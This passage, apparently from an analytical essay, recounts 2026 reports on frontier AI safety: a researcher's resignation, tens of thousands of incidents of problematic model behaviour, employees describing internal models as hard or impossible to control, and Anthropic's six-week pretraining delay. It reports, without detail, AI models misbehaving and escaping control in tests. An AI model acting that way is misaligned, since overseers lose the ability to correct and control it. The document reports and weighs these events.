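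In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (giving AI good aims), replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals. Such an agreement would probably be hard to reach.

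Later that month, Mills (2026) was the first to report, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

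The number of cases supports titotal's expectation that minor failures will come first and in large numbers. We can infer little about d from it, because nobody knows how many similar cases the companies have missed. So many minor failures could also make a serious warning harder to recognise. Knight's staff received 97 emails about an error and did not act on them.

More than two dozen people told Mills that, by late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. They described the models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow down releases, and Anthropic said it might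 hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face incident did involve an unreleased model.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for laws that would slow AI development, but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

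Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about how much the delay meant. One suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining another set of models and would be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thought it was more than a delay, because the company was making other sacrifices too, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safe.

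A six-week delay is long in an industry where, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is short compared with the gap that titotal's argument depends on. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks, so the delay postpones at most that much growth. In October, METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, and a six-week delay preserves that protection only briefly.

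The companies therefore heeded the warnings before anyone had died. But each decided for itself how long to stop, and none wanted to fall far behind the others. Investors don't seem to have been an obstacle for Anthropic. Its shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.
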